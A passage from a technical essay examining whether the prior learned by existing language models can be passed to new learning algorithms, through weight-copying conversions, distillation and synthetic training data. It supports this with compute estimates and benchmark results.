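Immediately after the swap, the model's prediction error was above 10. Guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give about 11.9, so the copied weights were initially close to useless. After 3 billion tokens of training to imitate the original, the model's MMLU score had recovered to 69.9%, compared with 72.5% before conversion. It recovered this quickly because the copied weights still held the knowledge and only the connections between the old and new parts needed repair.

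The linear layers also have a small sliding window, which speeds up training but could lead the network to rely on the window instead of learning to use the linear memory, which is harder. To prevent this, the team switched the window off at random half the time. The trained model relied mainly on the linear memory. It scored 62.2% on MMLU with only the linear memory and 23.7%, about the same as guessing, with only the window.

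Unlike the original, the converted model still couldn't handle long texts. It needed training on another 11 billion tokens, in stages, with passages of up to 512,000 tokens. On one test of finding an item hidden in 80,000 tokens, its score rose from 23.8% after the first stage to 89.0% after the third. The full conversion, including later training on instructions and reasoning, took 4,656 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about six days on 32 of them.

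Pan and colleagues say that SpikingBrain2.0 reaches more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's performance on general tests. That comparison uses the base version of Qwen3-4B, from before instruction training. Against the model they actually converted, the average over eight tests fell from 74.1% to 66.3%, which is 89% of the original. The losses were very uneven:

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SpikingBrain2.0-5B |
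|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.0 | 81.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| RULER (finding details in 32,000 tokens) | 85.6 | 50.9 |

The model got these scores before its final training on instructions and reasoning, which should improve some of them. After that training, it solved 33% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 77%, but it had received much more training of that kind.

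### What a conversion costs

A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights active per token and D is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction, and working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations.

For SpikingBrain-7B, this gives 6 × 7 billion × 150 billion, or about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba trained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, or 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the conversion used 0.8% as much compute. Pan and colleagues give a more cautious figure of 2% because they compare the conversion with a typical training run of 10 trillion tokens. The table applies the same formula to other conversions, using the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen3. HypeNet-5B is the hybrid that Chen and colleagues made from Qwen3-4B.

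| Converted model | Active weights | Conversion tokens | Conversion FLOP | Original's FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | 150 billion | 6.3 × 10^21 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 120 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 12 billion | 160 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 66 |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | 5 billion | 14 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2,100 |
| HypeNet-5B | 5 billion | 2.3 billion | 6.9 × 10^19 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 12,500 |

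The formula leaves out the extra compute used by attention over long passages, by running the original model for comparison, and by failed experiments. As a check, an A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 4,656 A100-hours can't have involved more than 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still only 0.6% of the compute used to train Qwen3-4B. By the formula, the transfer compute T in these four cases was between 66 and 12,500 times smaller than the compute used to train the source model, but only someone who already has the weights can make this saving.

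The token counts in these comparisons can mislead, because some conversions use about as many tokens as efficiently training a new model from scratch. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Priming that converted a model with 8 billion weights using 150 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the most efficient use of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, or 160 billion for a model of this size, so the same compute could almost have trained a new one from scratch. SpikingBrain-7B also used 150 billion tokens, slightly more than the 140 billion that the law gives for its size.

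But a new model trained on so little text would be much weaker. Developers now train models of this size on tens of trillions of tokens, far beyond the Chinchilla recommendation, because a small model that knows more is cheaper to use than a large one. Pan and colleagues also tested Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent network of the same size that its developers trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. It scored 63.2% on MMLU, slightly below SpikingBrain-7B, which had trained on about a fortieth as many tokens after conversion. The two datasets differed in quality, but the difference in token count is far too large for SpikingBrain to have learned most of what it knows from those tokens rather than inheriting it through the weights.

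### Losses in reasoning and retrieval

Chen and colleagues warn that their conversion may weaken instruction following and other behaviour learned after pretraining, and they call how to recover it efficiently an open question. Raje and colleagues, who developed a competing method, measured the losses. HypeNet-5B solved 14.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 92.3% for Qwen3-4B, and its average over several mathematics tests fell from 58.5% to 6.4%.

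It also retrieved only 58% of the details hidden in long texts, while the original retrieved nearly all. Chen and colleagues had published much better results, but their tests hid only one item in each text. Raje and colleagues added tests with several similar items, or with several items to find at once. Since HypeNet's training text came from educational web pages, the mathematics scores may be partly due to the loss of instruction training rather than the change of architecture.

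According to Raje and colleagues, the main cause is that a converted model makes small mistakes as it writes, and these accumulate in its compressed memory. Training on finished texts doesn't teach it to recover from them. Their method begins with similar steps, then has the converted model write its own answers while the original scores each token. With 3 billion tokens in total, a converted Qwen3-4B matched the original on retrieval and kept 83% of its average mathematics score. A converted MiMo-7B, Xiaomi's reasoning model, kept 93%. The two models kept 87% and 94% of their common-sense performance, respectively.

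So premise 3 holds fairly well for knowledge. Longer chains of reasoning also transfer, but only partly, and transferring them takes a lot of training relative to the rest of the conversion. Priming did well on long reasoning too, but it kept half of the original attention layers and used fifty times as many tokens.

### The learning algorithm stays the same

All of these conversions keep the same learning algorithm, with the network still learning by gradient descent to predict the next token. Raje and colleagues mention work that goes a little further by turning ordinary language models into diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens in any order. This changes the objective, but training still uses gradient descent.

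What does change is the way the model handles information while reading a prompt. Several of the newer recurrent layers use what engineers call the delta rule. The memory S first predicts the value that belongs with a key k. The layer compares the prediction with the actual value v and corrects part of the error:

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here v and k are columns of numbers, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. This update is a single step of gradient descent on the squared error, so the layer is itself a small learning algorithm. This kind of conversion replaces the model's temporary learning procedure without changing the permanent one.

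Feed-forward blocks seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, and conversion leaves them almost unchanged. SpikingBrain2.0 kept 95% of the original model's MMLU score but only 59% of its retrieval score, which depends on the attention layers that the team replaced. In-context learning also relies on attention, so it may be harder to transfer than factual knowledge.

The more successful hybrids also partly avoid the problem by keeping a quarter of the original attention layers. When Chen and colleagues applied an older method that replaces every attention layer, the model matched their hybrid on common sense but found none of the hidden items in texts of 64,000 tokens. Replacing all the attention layers, which a brain-like design would presumably require, has given the worst results.

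Copying weights also requires the new architecture to have a matching place for each set. Linear attention does, because it uses the same queries, keys and values as the layer it replaces. A model of the cortex built from sparse, recurrent circuits might not, and a developer could then use only the original model's outputs. A new rule for updating an otherwise ordinary network would be easier to combine with old weights, but it might need information that the weight file doesn't contain, such as the separate learning rate that Sutton wants for every weight.

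### How old weights can obstruct new learning

Even if a new algorithm can use the copied weights, they could make it a worse learner than one that starts from random weights. In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then continued on all of it, which is called warm-starting. They trained other classifiers on the full dataset from random weights. Both groups fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started networks did worse on new images. Ash and Adams largely removed the difference by shrinking the old weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before continuing, and they still kept much of the training time saved by warm-starting.

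Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured the benefit of old weights in 2021. They trained models on English text, then on computer code, and compared them with models trained on code alone. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra code that a model starting from random weights would need to reach the same error. It followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

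D_F is the amount of code in the second stage, N is the number of weights, and k is a constant. With ten times as much code, D_T grows by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio D_T/D_F falls by a factor of 6.6. With a model ten times as large, D_T grows by a factor of 2.4. Pretrained weights therefore help most when the model is large and has little new data, as a sample-efficient learner would. Small models with plenty of code did worse with pretraining than without it. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the old weights seemed too rigid to adapt.

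A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn over a long series of tasks, a problem that Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues called loss of plasticity. They trained networks to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early pair to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the level of a simple linear classifier. Many units had stopped responding to anything, and the weights had grown large. In their 2024 paper in *Nature*, they showed that continual backprop, which replaces the units a network uses least, could preserve the ability to learn.

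These experiments used networks far smaller than current language models, but researchers have found related effects in language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that OLMo-1B, a small open model, did more than 2% worse after instruction training when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They concluded that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so later changes do more damage to what the model has already learned. This differs from ossification, in which the weights change too little.

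*From Acceleration to Saturation* (Liew and Kato, 2025) extended the scaling approach to models pretrained in two rounds. The more tokens a model had seen in the first round, the more slowly additional tokens improved it in the second. A network initialized from a well-trained model therefore starts out better but improves more slowly, so a network starting from random weights could catch up if it trained for long enough.

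The conversion results are more encouraging, at least for short runs. Qwen3 had already trained on 36 trillion tokens, far more for its size than any OLMo version in the comparison, yet its converted versions recovered most of their knowledge within a few billion tokens. For SpikingBrain-76B, Pan and colleagues randomized some of the copied feed-forward weights to help the copies specialise. This brought no meaningful improvement, so a lack of fresh random weights was probably not what limited the model.

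However, the tests after conversion mostly measured skills that the original model already had. None compared how quickly a converted model and a randomly initialised one learn something unfamiliar, which matters most for a new algorithm that keeps learning after the transfer. Springer and colleagues' result also suggests that the finished model may not be the best one to copy. Weights saved earlier in pretraining contain less knowledge but may adapt more easily. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate weights for its OLMo models, but most developers release only the final ones.

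## Distillation: training on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can have different architectures, so a developer could use distillation even if a new algorithm couldn't use a transformer's weights. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, thought researchers had been slow to see this because they identified a network's knowledge with the values of its weights. They suggested treating knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different kind of network can also learn. Premise 3 then depends on how much of the teacher's prior the student can learn from the teacher's outputs, and on how the expense of distillation compares with that of finding the prior again.

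### What soft probabilities add

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues add a temperature, T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. During training, teacher and student both use the higher temperature. Afterwards the student goes back to T = 1. If p_i is the teacher's softened probability for answer i and q_i is the student's, the loss is

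L = −λ T² Σ_i p_i log q_i − (1 − λ) log r

Here r is the probability that the student gives the correct answer at T = 1, and λ weights copying the teacher against fitting the true label. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradient from the first term by a factor of about T², and multiplying that term by T² compensates. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher.

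Their own illustration is a photograph of a BMW, which a good classifier might just possibly take for a garbage truck but almost never for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores for the three answers are 10, 4 and 0:

| Answer | Bare label | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 100% | 99.75% | 76.6% |
| Garbage truck | 0% | 0.25% | 17.1% |
| Carrot | 0% | 0.005% | 6.3% |

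Suppose one student has the same scores as the teacher and another has the truck and carrot scores swapped. Both give BMW a probability of 99.75%, so with the label alone both have a loss of 0.0025, and the second student isn't penalized for its mistake. Measured against the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, their losses are 0.018 and 0.028. At T = 4, before multiplying by T², they are 0.68 and 0.79, so the penalty for the mistake is about eleven times larger. The second student learns from a single photograph that cars look more like trucks than like carrots, which will help it with vehicles it has never seen.

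Hinton and colleagues trained a student to read handwritten digits without showing it a single 3. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits still indicated which ones looked a little like a 3. After the researchers adjusted one number to correct the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. In a speech recognition task, they gave a network only 3% of the training data. Its accuracy peaked at 44.5% with ordinary labels but reached 57.0% with the teacher's probabilities, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on all the data. The teacher had used the full dataset, so somebody still had to collect and process it once, but the student needed only about a thirtieth of it.

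### Full probabilities, sampled text and the student's own attempts

A language model used as the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. A student that trains on these full probabilities gets the same kind of information as in the BMW example, with over 100,000 possible answers instead of three. The developer needs access to the probabilities, which usually means running the teacher directly.

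Training the student on text the teacher writes is simpler, but each position then shows only the token the teacher picked. In the BMW example, "carrot" would come up about once in 22,000 answers sampled from the teacher at T = 1. A student can still learn a great deal from sampled text when it includes worked reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions generated with its reasoning model R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

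Both methods leave the student unprepared for its own mistakes, the weakness that Raje and colleagues found in converted models. On-policy distillation, like their remedy, trains the student on its own attempts. The penalty for each token the student writes is log(student's probability for that token / teacher's probability for it). If both gave the token 50%, the penalty is zero. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher only 5%, the penalty is log 10, or 2.3, and training makes that token less likely.

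Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both train the student on its own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token. Reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem typically checks only the final answer, so an attempt of several thousand tokens earns one reward, and the student needs many attempts to learn which steps mattered.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a model with 8 billion weights. After distillation on text written by larger Qwen3 models, the model solved 55.0% of the AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning but rose to 93.3% after on-policy distillation.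 The Qwen team took this as a sign that distillation widens what a model can do, but the test has 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem.

Neither figure includes the training of the teachers, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison is a fair match for premise 3 because reinforcement learning, like evolution, is a computationally intensive search guided by rare rewards. Passing on the results of that search took about a tenth of the computation of repeating it on the smaller model, and the outcome was better. But the Qwen models shared a vocabulary, a design and much of their training data, and the search had produced skill at particular kinds of problem, not a new way of learning.

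### When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation saves much less when the alternative is ordinary pretraining, in which every token already gives the learner a correction. The largest controlled study is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, and in others they did the reverse. The students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities, at T = 1. From the results, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a student's error to within about 1%:

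student's error = teacher's error + a term for how well the student can imitate the teacher

The second term shrinks as the student gets more weights and training tokens. Teacher size and training data matter only through their effect on the teacher's final error.

With a limited number of tokens, distilled students did better than students trained on the text itself. Ordinary training always caught up given enough tokens or compute, but larger students needed more to reach that point. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is worthwhile only below that point, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. When they counted the compute for training the teacher as part of a single student's total, ordinary training with the same total compute always gave lower error. They point out that the opposite result would have been strange, since it would mean that learning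 from another model fits the data better than fitting it directly.

Distillation takes extra compute even when the teacher already exists, because the teacher has to process every token that the student trains on. By the usual estimate, training a student with N_S weights on the outputs of a teacher with N_T weights takes about 6 N_S + 2 N_T FLOP per token. For a student with 1 billion weights and a teacher with 10 billion, that is 26 billion FLOP per token, compared with 6 billion for the student alone. A developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for other students, which spreads the teacher's compute over several models.

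Borrowing a prior meets these conditions because it starts from models that others have already trained. But a student that starts from random weights still needs a long training run. The Qwen3 conversions, which copied the weights, took far fewer tokens than distilling a comparable student from scratch would.

### Strong and weak teachers

Busbridge and colleagues also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. As the teachers improved, the students' probabilities differed more from the teachers', and beyond a certain point the students' own predictions of the text got worse too. A limited student does better with targets it can roughly match than with fine distinctions it can't reproduce. In the fitted formula, the effect depends on how well the two models learn, including how well training can find good weights for them, so a difference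 in size is only one cause. The larger the student, the more accurate its best teacher is.

A student that learns as efficiently as the brain might be a better learner than any available teacher. Under the formula, a student with unlimited size and data ends up with exactly the teacher's error, so imitation alone would hold a better learner back. However, some students in the experiments outperformed their teachers.

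In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) studied weak teachers more closely. They trained 24 teachers, with 0.7 to 8 billion weights, on 10 to 300 billion tokens each. They paired each teacher with the same student, which had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens. Unlike Busbridge and colleagues, they trained the student on a mixture of the real text and the teacher's probabilities, and chose the best mixture for each teacher. They measured the student's error on text like the training data and on 11 other kinds of text, and its accuracy on 15 tests.

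Most of the teachers improved the student. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved it by 1.0% on familiar text, 3.5% on unfamiliar text and 1.5% on the tests. The larger gains on unfamiliar text suggest that distillation helps the student generalise as well as fit the data more closely. Stronger teachers were not always better. Among those trained on 300 billion tokens, a teacher of the student's own size raised test accuracy by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion weights raised it by only 2.8%.

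The most striking claim is that a teacher smaller and less trained than its student, with 0.7 billion weights and 30 billion training tokens, still improved the student's test accuracy by a relative 1.3%, or about half a percentage point on a baseline of about 40%. The same teacher made the student slightly worse on both kinds of text. In Lu and Liu's results, two models with 3.8 billion weights and 50 billion training tokens each, trained with different seeds, differ by 0.7 points in test accuracy. A gain of half a point could therefore be chance, especially since the researchers picked the best of six mixtures.

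Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much training a teacher replaces. One of the best teachers for familiar text, with 8 billion weights and 80 billion training tokens, lowered the student's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are) by 4.3%. Ordinary training would need about 70 billion tokens instead of 50 billion to reach the same perplexity. The extra 20 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, but running the teacher over the student's 50 billion took about 8 × 10^20. For pretraining on plentiful text, then, training the student for longer would have taken less compute. A developer gains most from a teacher's probabilities when data is scarce, as in the speech experiment, or when the teacher's skill came from a long search, as in Qwen3.

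### Students unlike their teachers

Most distillation experiments pair two transformers from the same family. A different kind of learner may not divide text in the same way. Each language model has a tokenizer that splits text into tokens from its vocabulary, and a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. The usual loss compares the two models' probabilities for each token, so it can't be applied directly when one vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the other has 32,000. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, avoid this problem by using bytes, the units in which computers store text. They convert the teacher's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, add a temporary output layer to the student that also predicts bytes, and remove the layer after training. The method did about as well as much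 more complicated ones, but no method improved results on every test, and Singh and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

In *Turning the TIDE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distilled between diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens. The two teachers had 16 billion and 8 billion weights, and the student had 0.6 billion. The student differed from both teachers in architecture and attention mechanism, and from the larger one in tokenizer too. Even a good teacher's predictions are often unreliable when most of a text is hidden, so they gave the teacher less influence when more tokens were hidden. They also increased its influence as training went on. In some versions, they split the hidden tokens into two halves and showed the teacher each half in turn while it predicted the other. For the pair with different tokenizers, they compared the probabilities the two models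 gave to matching stretches of text.

The best method raised the student's average on eight tests only from 32.7% without a teacher to 34.2%. Two simpler methods lowered it, to 30.6% and 32.3%, so careless transfer between unlike models can do harm. The ordinary Qwen model from which the student was converted averaged 40.9%, so distillation recovered less than a fifth of what the conversion lost. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a programming test on which a distilled student scored 48.8% and the ordinary Qwen model 32.3%, but the student had already reached 46.3% without a teacher. As in the conversions, all of these models learn by gradient descent.

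In *Evaluating distillation methods for data-efficient syntax learning*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on between 10,000 and 5 million sentences. Training a student to match a teacher's output probabilities greatly reduced the data it needed, while training it to match the teacher's attention patterns barely helped, even on tests of grammar. This is encouraging for a new kind of learner, because if outputs carry most of the useful information, a brain-like network would lose little by having no layers that match a transformer's.

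The learner would still need to produce probabilities and have some way to correct them towards a target. Training on text sampled from the teacher requires less, because any learner that can learn from human writing can also learn from a teacher's writing.

### Distilling a prior

The experiments so far transferred knowledge and skills. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) is the closest anyone has come to transferring a prior by itself. The teacher was a Bayesian program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi rather than a neural network. It learns rules such as "one or more copies of AB" from example strings. The program builds these rules from a few basic operations and gives shorter rules a higher probability before it sees any data. This prior lets it learn many rules from ten or fewer examples, but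 its search is too slow for ordinary language.

McCoy and Griffiths used the prior to generate practice tasks for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Each of 25,000 rounds had the same steps:

1. Draw a rule at random from the Bayesian prior, so that simple rules come up more often, and use it to produce a training set and a test set.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training set.
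3. Measure the copy's errors on the test set.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn this rule better.

This is meta-learning, with two loops. The inner loop, like learning within a lifetime, trains the network on a task. The outer loop, like evolution, adjusts the starting weights so that the network learns well from them, regardless of what it can do before it learns. The network receives only tasks from the Bayesian program, so the method works even though the program searches through symbolic rules and the network uses gradient descent.

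The researchers then tested the network on 56 artificial languages. The meta-trained network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach a given level of performance, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most five minutes per language, while the program took between one minute and seven days. The method worked less well with transformers, probably because they are worse than LSTMs at some of the operations these languages require.

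For ordinary language, McCoy and Griffiths used 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, roughly what a person encounters in a year by Patel's estimate. In their preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that the meta-trained network did better than a standard one on recursion (phrases nested inside similar phrases) and priming (the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure). So a prior drawn from artificial strings had some effect on how the network handled real English. A published reply, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not support the claim that the network learns English rapidly.

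The results on artificial languages have also drawn criticism. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) say that the method provides good starting weights and not a prior, because a Bayesian prior keeps influencing the learner throughout training. Starting weights do count as a prior in the broader sense, but Well and colleagues show that their influence can fade with further training. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on small samples for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for about 50 more, it began to memorise its examples and did worse on new strings.

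They also found that the original tests, which covered only the 25 most common strings in each language, were too easy. In one language, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 A's each, the meta-trained network scored perfectly on the original test, but it ended strings at the right point only up to 38 A's. Training on 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian program learns the rule itself and can handle any length. Still, the network went well beyond its examples. In one run, it saw only ten strings, none with more than four A's, and counted correctly up to 51.

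Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, conclude that meta-learning builds useful parts, such as a counter, into the network's starting weights, and that the network can then apply these to new languages. Practice on complicated rules did not make the network worse, as it should have if the network had absorbed a general preference for simple ones. Practice on a single well-chosen language could help as much as practice on 5,000. The benefit disappeared when the researchers switched to a type of network that is bad at counting.

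If they are right, the experiment transferred something useful but narrower than a preference for simplicity. It also suggests a limit on what can be transferred, since the student's architecture must be able to implement the mechanisms the tasks require.

### The ability to learn

A few other experiments have distilled ways of learning instead of fixed answers. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer to predict each next action in the complete learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents, which required it to learn how the agents improved. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer got better from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights, and it needed fewer attempts than the agents it had imitated. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate how an ideal Bayesian reasoner revises its beliefs as evidence arrives,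 and the models became better at reasoning about probabilities in general.

These studies did transfer learning procedures, but each covered a limited range of tasks, and the researchers already knew how the teacher programs learned. McCoy and Griffiths could generate endless tasks because their teacher's prior was written as a short set of rules. Nobody can write down a large language model's prior, and its ordinary answers mostly show what it knows. Nobody has yet distilled such a model into a learner with a different algorithm and then measured how many examples that learner needs to learn something the teacher never covered. The meta-learning approach would also need tasks that exercise the language model's useful habits without drawing on its memorised facts, and the language model would probably have to write them.

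## Synthetic curricula: data, tasks and rewards written by existing models

A synthetic curriculum is training material that an existing model produces for another learner, such as texts, exercises, simulated worlds or rewards. Using one puts fewer constraints on a new algorithm than copying weights or learning from a teacher's probabilities. An engineer could use the same textbook or simulator to train a transformer or a model of the cortex, as long as the learner can read the text or act in the simulator.

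In return, the learner has to do all of the learning itself. The transfer cost T is the compute used to write the material and to train the learner on it, and premise 3 requires T to be far below S. Most experiments measure only how much sooner a language model reaches a given level of performance when other models have written part of its training text.

### The phi models

Microsoft's phi series made training on model-written data well known. Phi-1, from June 2023, is a model with 1.3 billion weights trained to write Python. Its training data consisted of about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and web text, plus about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved half the problems on a standard programming test, more than many much larger models of the time.

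Later versions used far more text. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Microsoft trained phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, on 9.8 trillion tokens, using 1,920 H100 chips for 21 days. That is 700 tokens per weight, or 35 times the Chinchilla recommendation, so high-quality training data had not removed the need for large amounts of text.

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, say that earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4, while phi-4 substantially surpasses this teacher on science and mathematics questions. Phi-4 scored 56% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 51% for GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. This advantage in some kinds of reasoning did not extend to factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3% against GPT-4o's 39%.

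This is possible because Microsoft revised and filtered the teacher's output before using it for training. It had models criticise and rewrite their drafts, ran generated code to see whether it worked, and compared several answers to the same question. These steps can make the average training example better than the teacher's average answer. However, the results come from Microsoft's own tests, and changes to later training stages also contributed to them.

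### Rewriting the web

Having a large model write textbooks from scratch is expensive, and the results tend to be repetitive. Developers have mostly moved to having a smaller model rewrite existing web pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or other formats. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a 20-trillion-token training set for the company Arcee AI, more than half of it synthetic.

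In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models to measure the benefit of synthetic data. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on newly generated textbooks was clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

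The speed-up doesn't count the compute used for rewriting. The generator, Mistral-7B, uses about 14 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so each rewritten token takes about 28 billion if the rewrite is as long as the original. Training a student with 1 billion weights takes 6 billion FLOP per token. When a third of the text is rewritten, generation adds about 9 billion FLOP per training token, which reduces a five- to tenfold saving to two- to fourfold. A developer recovers most of the difference by reusing the text for many students or by training a much larger student.

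*BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports a larger figure, a 7.7-fold speed-up. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data matched the score of an identical model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a web collection. Part of the gain comes from selection, because BeyondWeb rewrites carefully selected pages, while RedPajama is barely filtered. The speed-up over an earlier synthetic dataset from Nvidia was 2.7-fold.

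DatologyAI's smaller experiments help to explain the gain. Each trained a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over 14 tests:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of good web text | 46.2% |
| Half web text, half a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Half web text, half summaries of it | 46.7% |
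| Half web text, half higher-quality rewrites of it | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Continuations helped only as much as extra web text would have, although the model that generated them had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. Plain summaries did slightly better, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from stating the same information in fewer words.

The size of the generator usually matters little. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma models to turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. A student trained partly on the 1-billion-weight model's output scored 15.3 on average, against 14.8 with the 27-billion-weight model. Kang and colleagues found no gain from generators above 8 billion weights, and DatologyAI found little gain above 3 billion. But *Synthetic Mixed Training*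 (2026) reports that when the aim is to teach a model particular facts, a larger generator writes more useful documents, though not more useful questions and answers.

If students were learning the generator's own knowledge or reasoning, a generator 27 times as large should have improved them more. Most of the content evidently comes from the original pages, and the generator improves the presentation. Rewriting therefore makes human text easier to learn from but transfers little of the knowledge or reasoning that a leading model has and a small one lacks.

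Niklaus and colleagues also found that the variety of the synthetic text mattered more than how closely it followed the instructions. Qwen3 followed the instructions every time, but over three quarters of its outputs began with "Problem:". SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of cases, yet its more varied output produced better students. The best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic, well above the 30% in the earlier study by Kang and colleagues. Kang and colleagues measured prediction error on ordinary text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used question-answering tests, which favour training text in question-and-answer form. On some tests of common sense, students trained on the synthetic formats did worse than those trained on web text.

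Synthetic data is most relevant to sample-efficient learning when real text is scarce. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens of real text, with no limit on compute. Patel estimates that a person encounters about that much text by adulthood. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote each document up to 32 times. With these rewrites, the smaller model performed as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and further rewriting would probably have added little.

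The gain rose to 1.80 when Kim and colleagues turned each document into one long "megadocument". They cut the document into pieces, had Llama write a short line of reasoning leading from the text so far to the next piece, and joined it all together. The student was still far less efficient than a person, and the method needed a lot of generated text. The 32 rewrites come to about 3.7 billion tokens and replaced about 96 million real ones, or nearly 40 generated tokens for each real one.

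### Exercises without facts

If much of a useful prior consists of general habits, such as tracking what depends on what, a learner might acquire those habits from material that contains no facts. Researchers call training on such material before ordinary pretraining "pre-pretraining".

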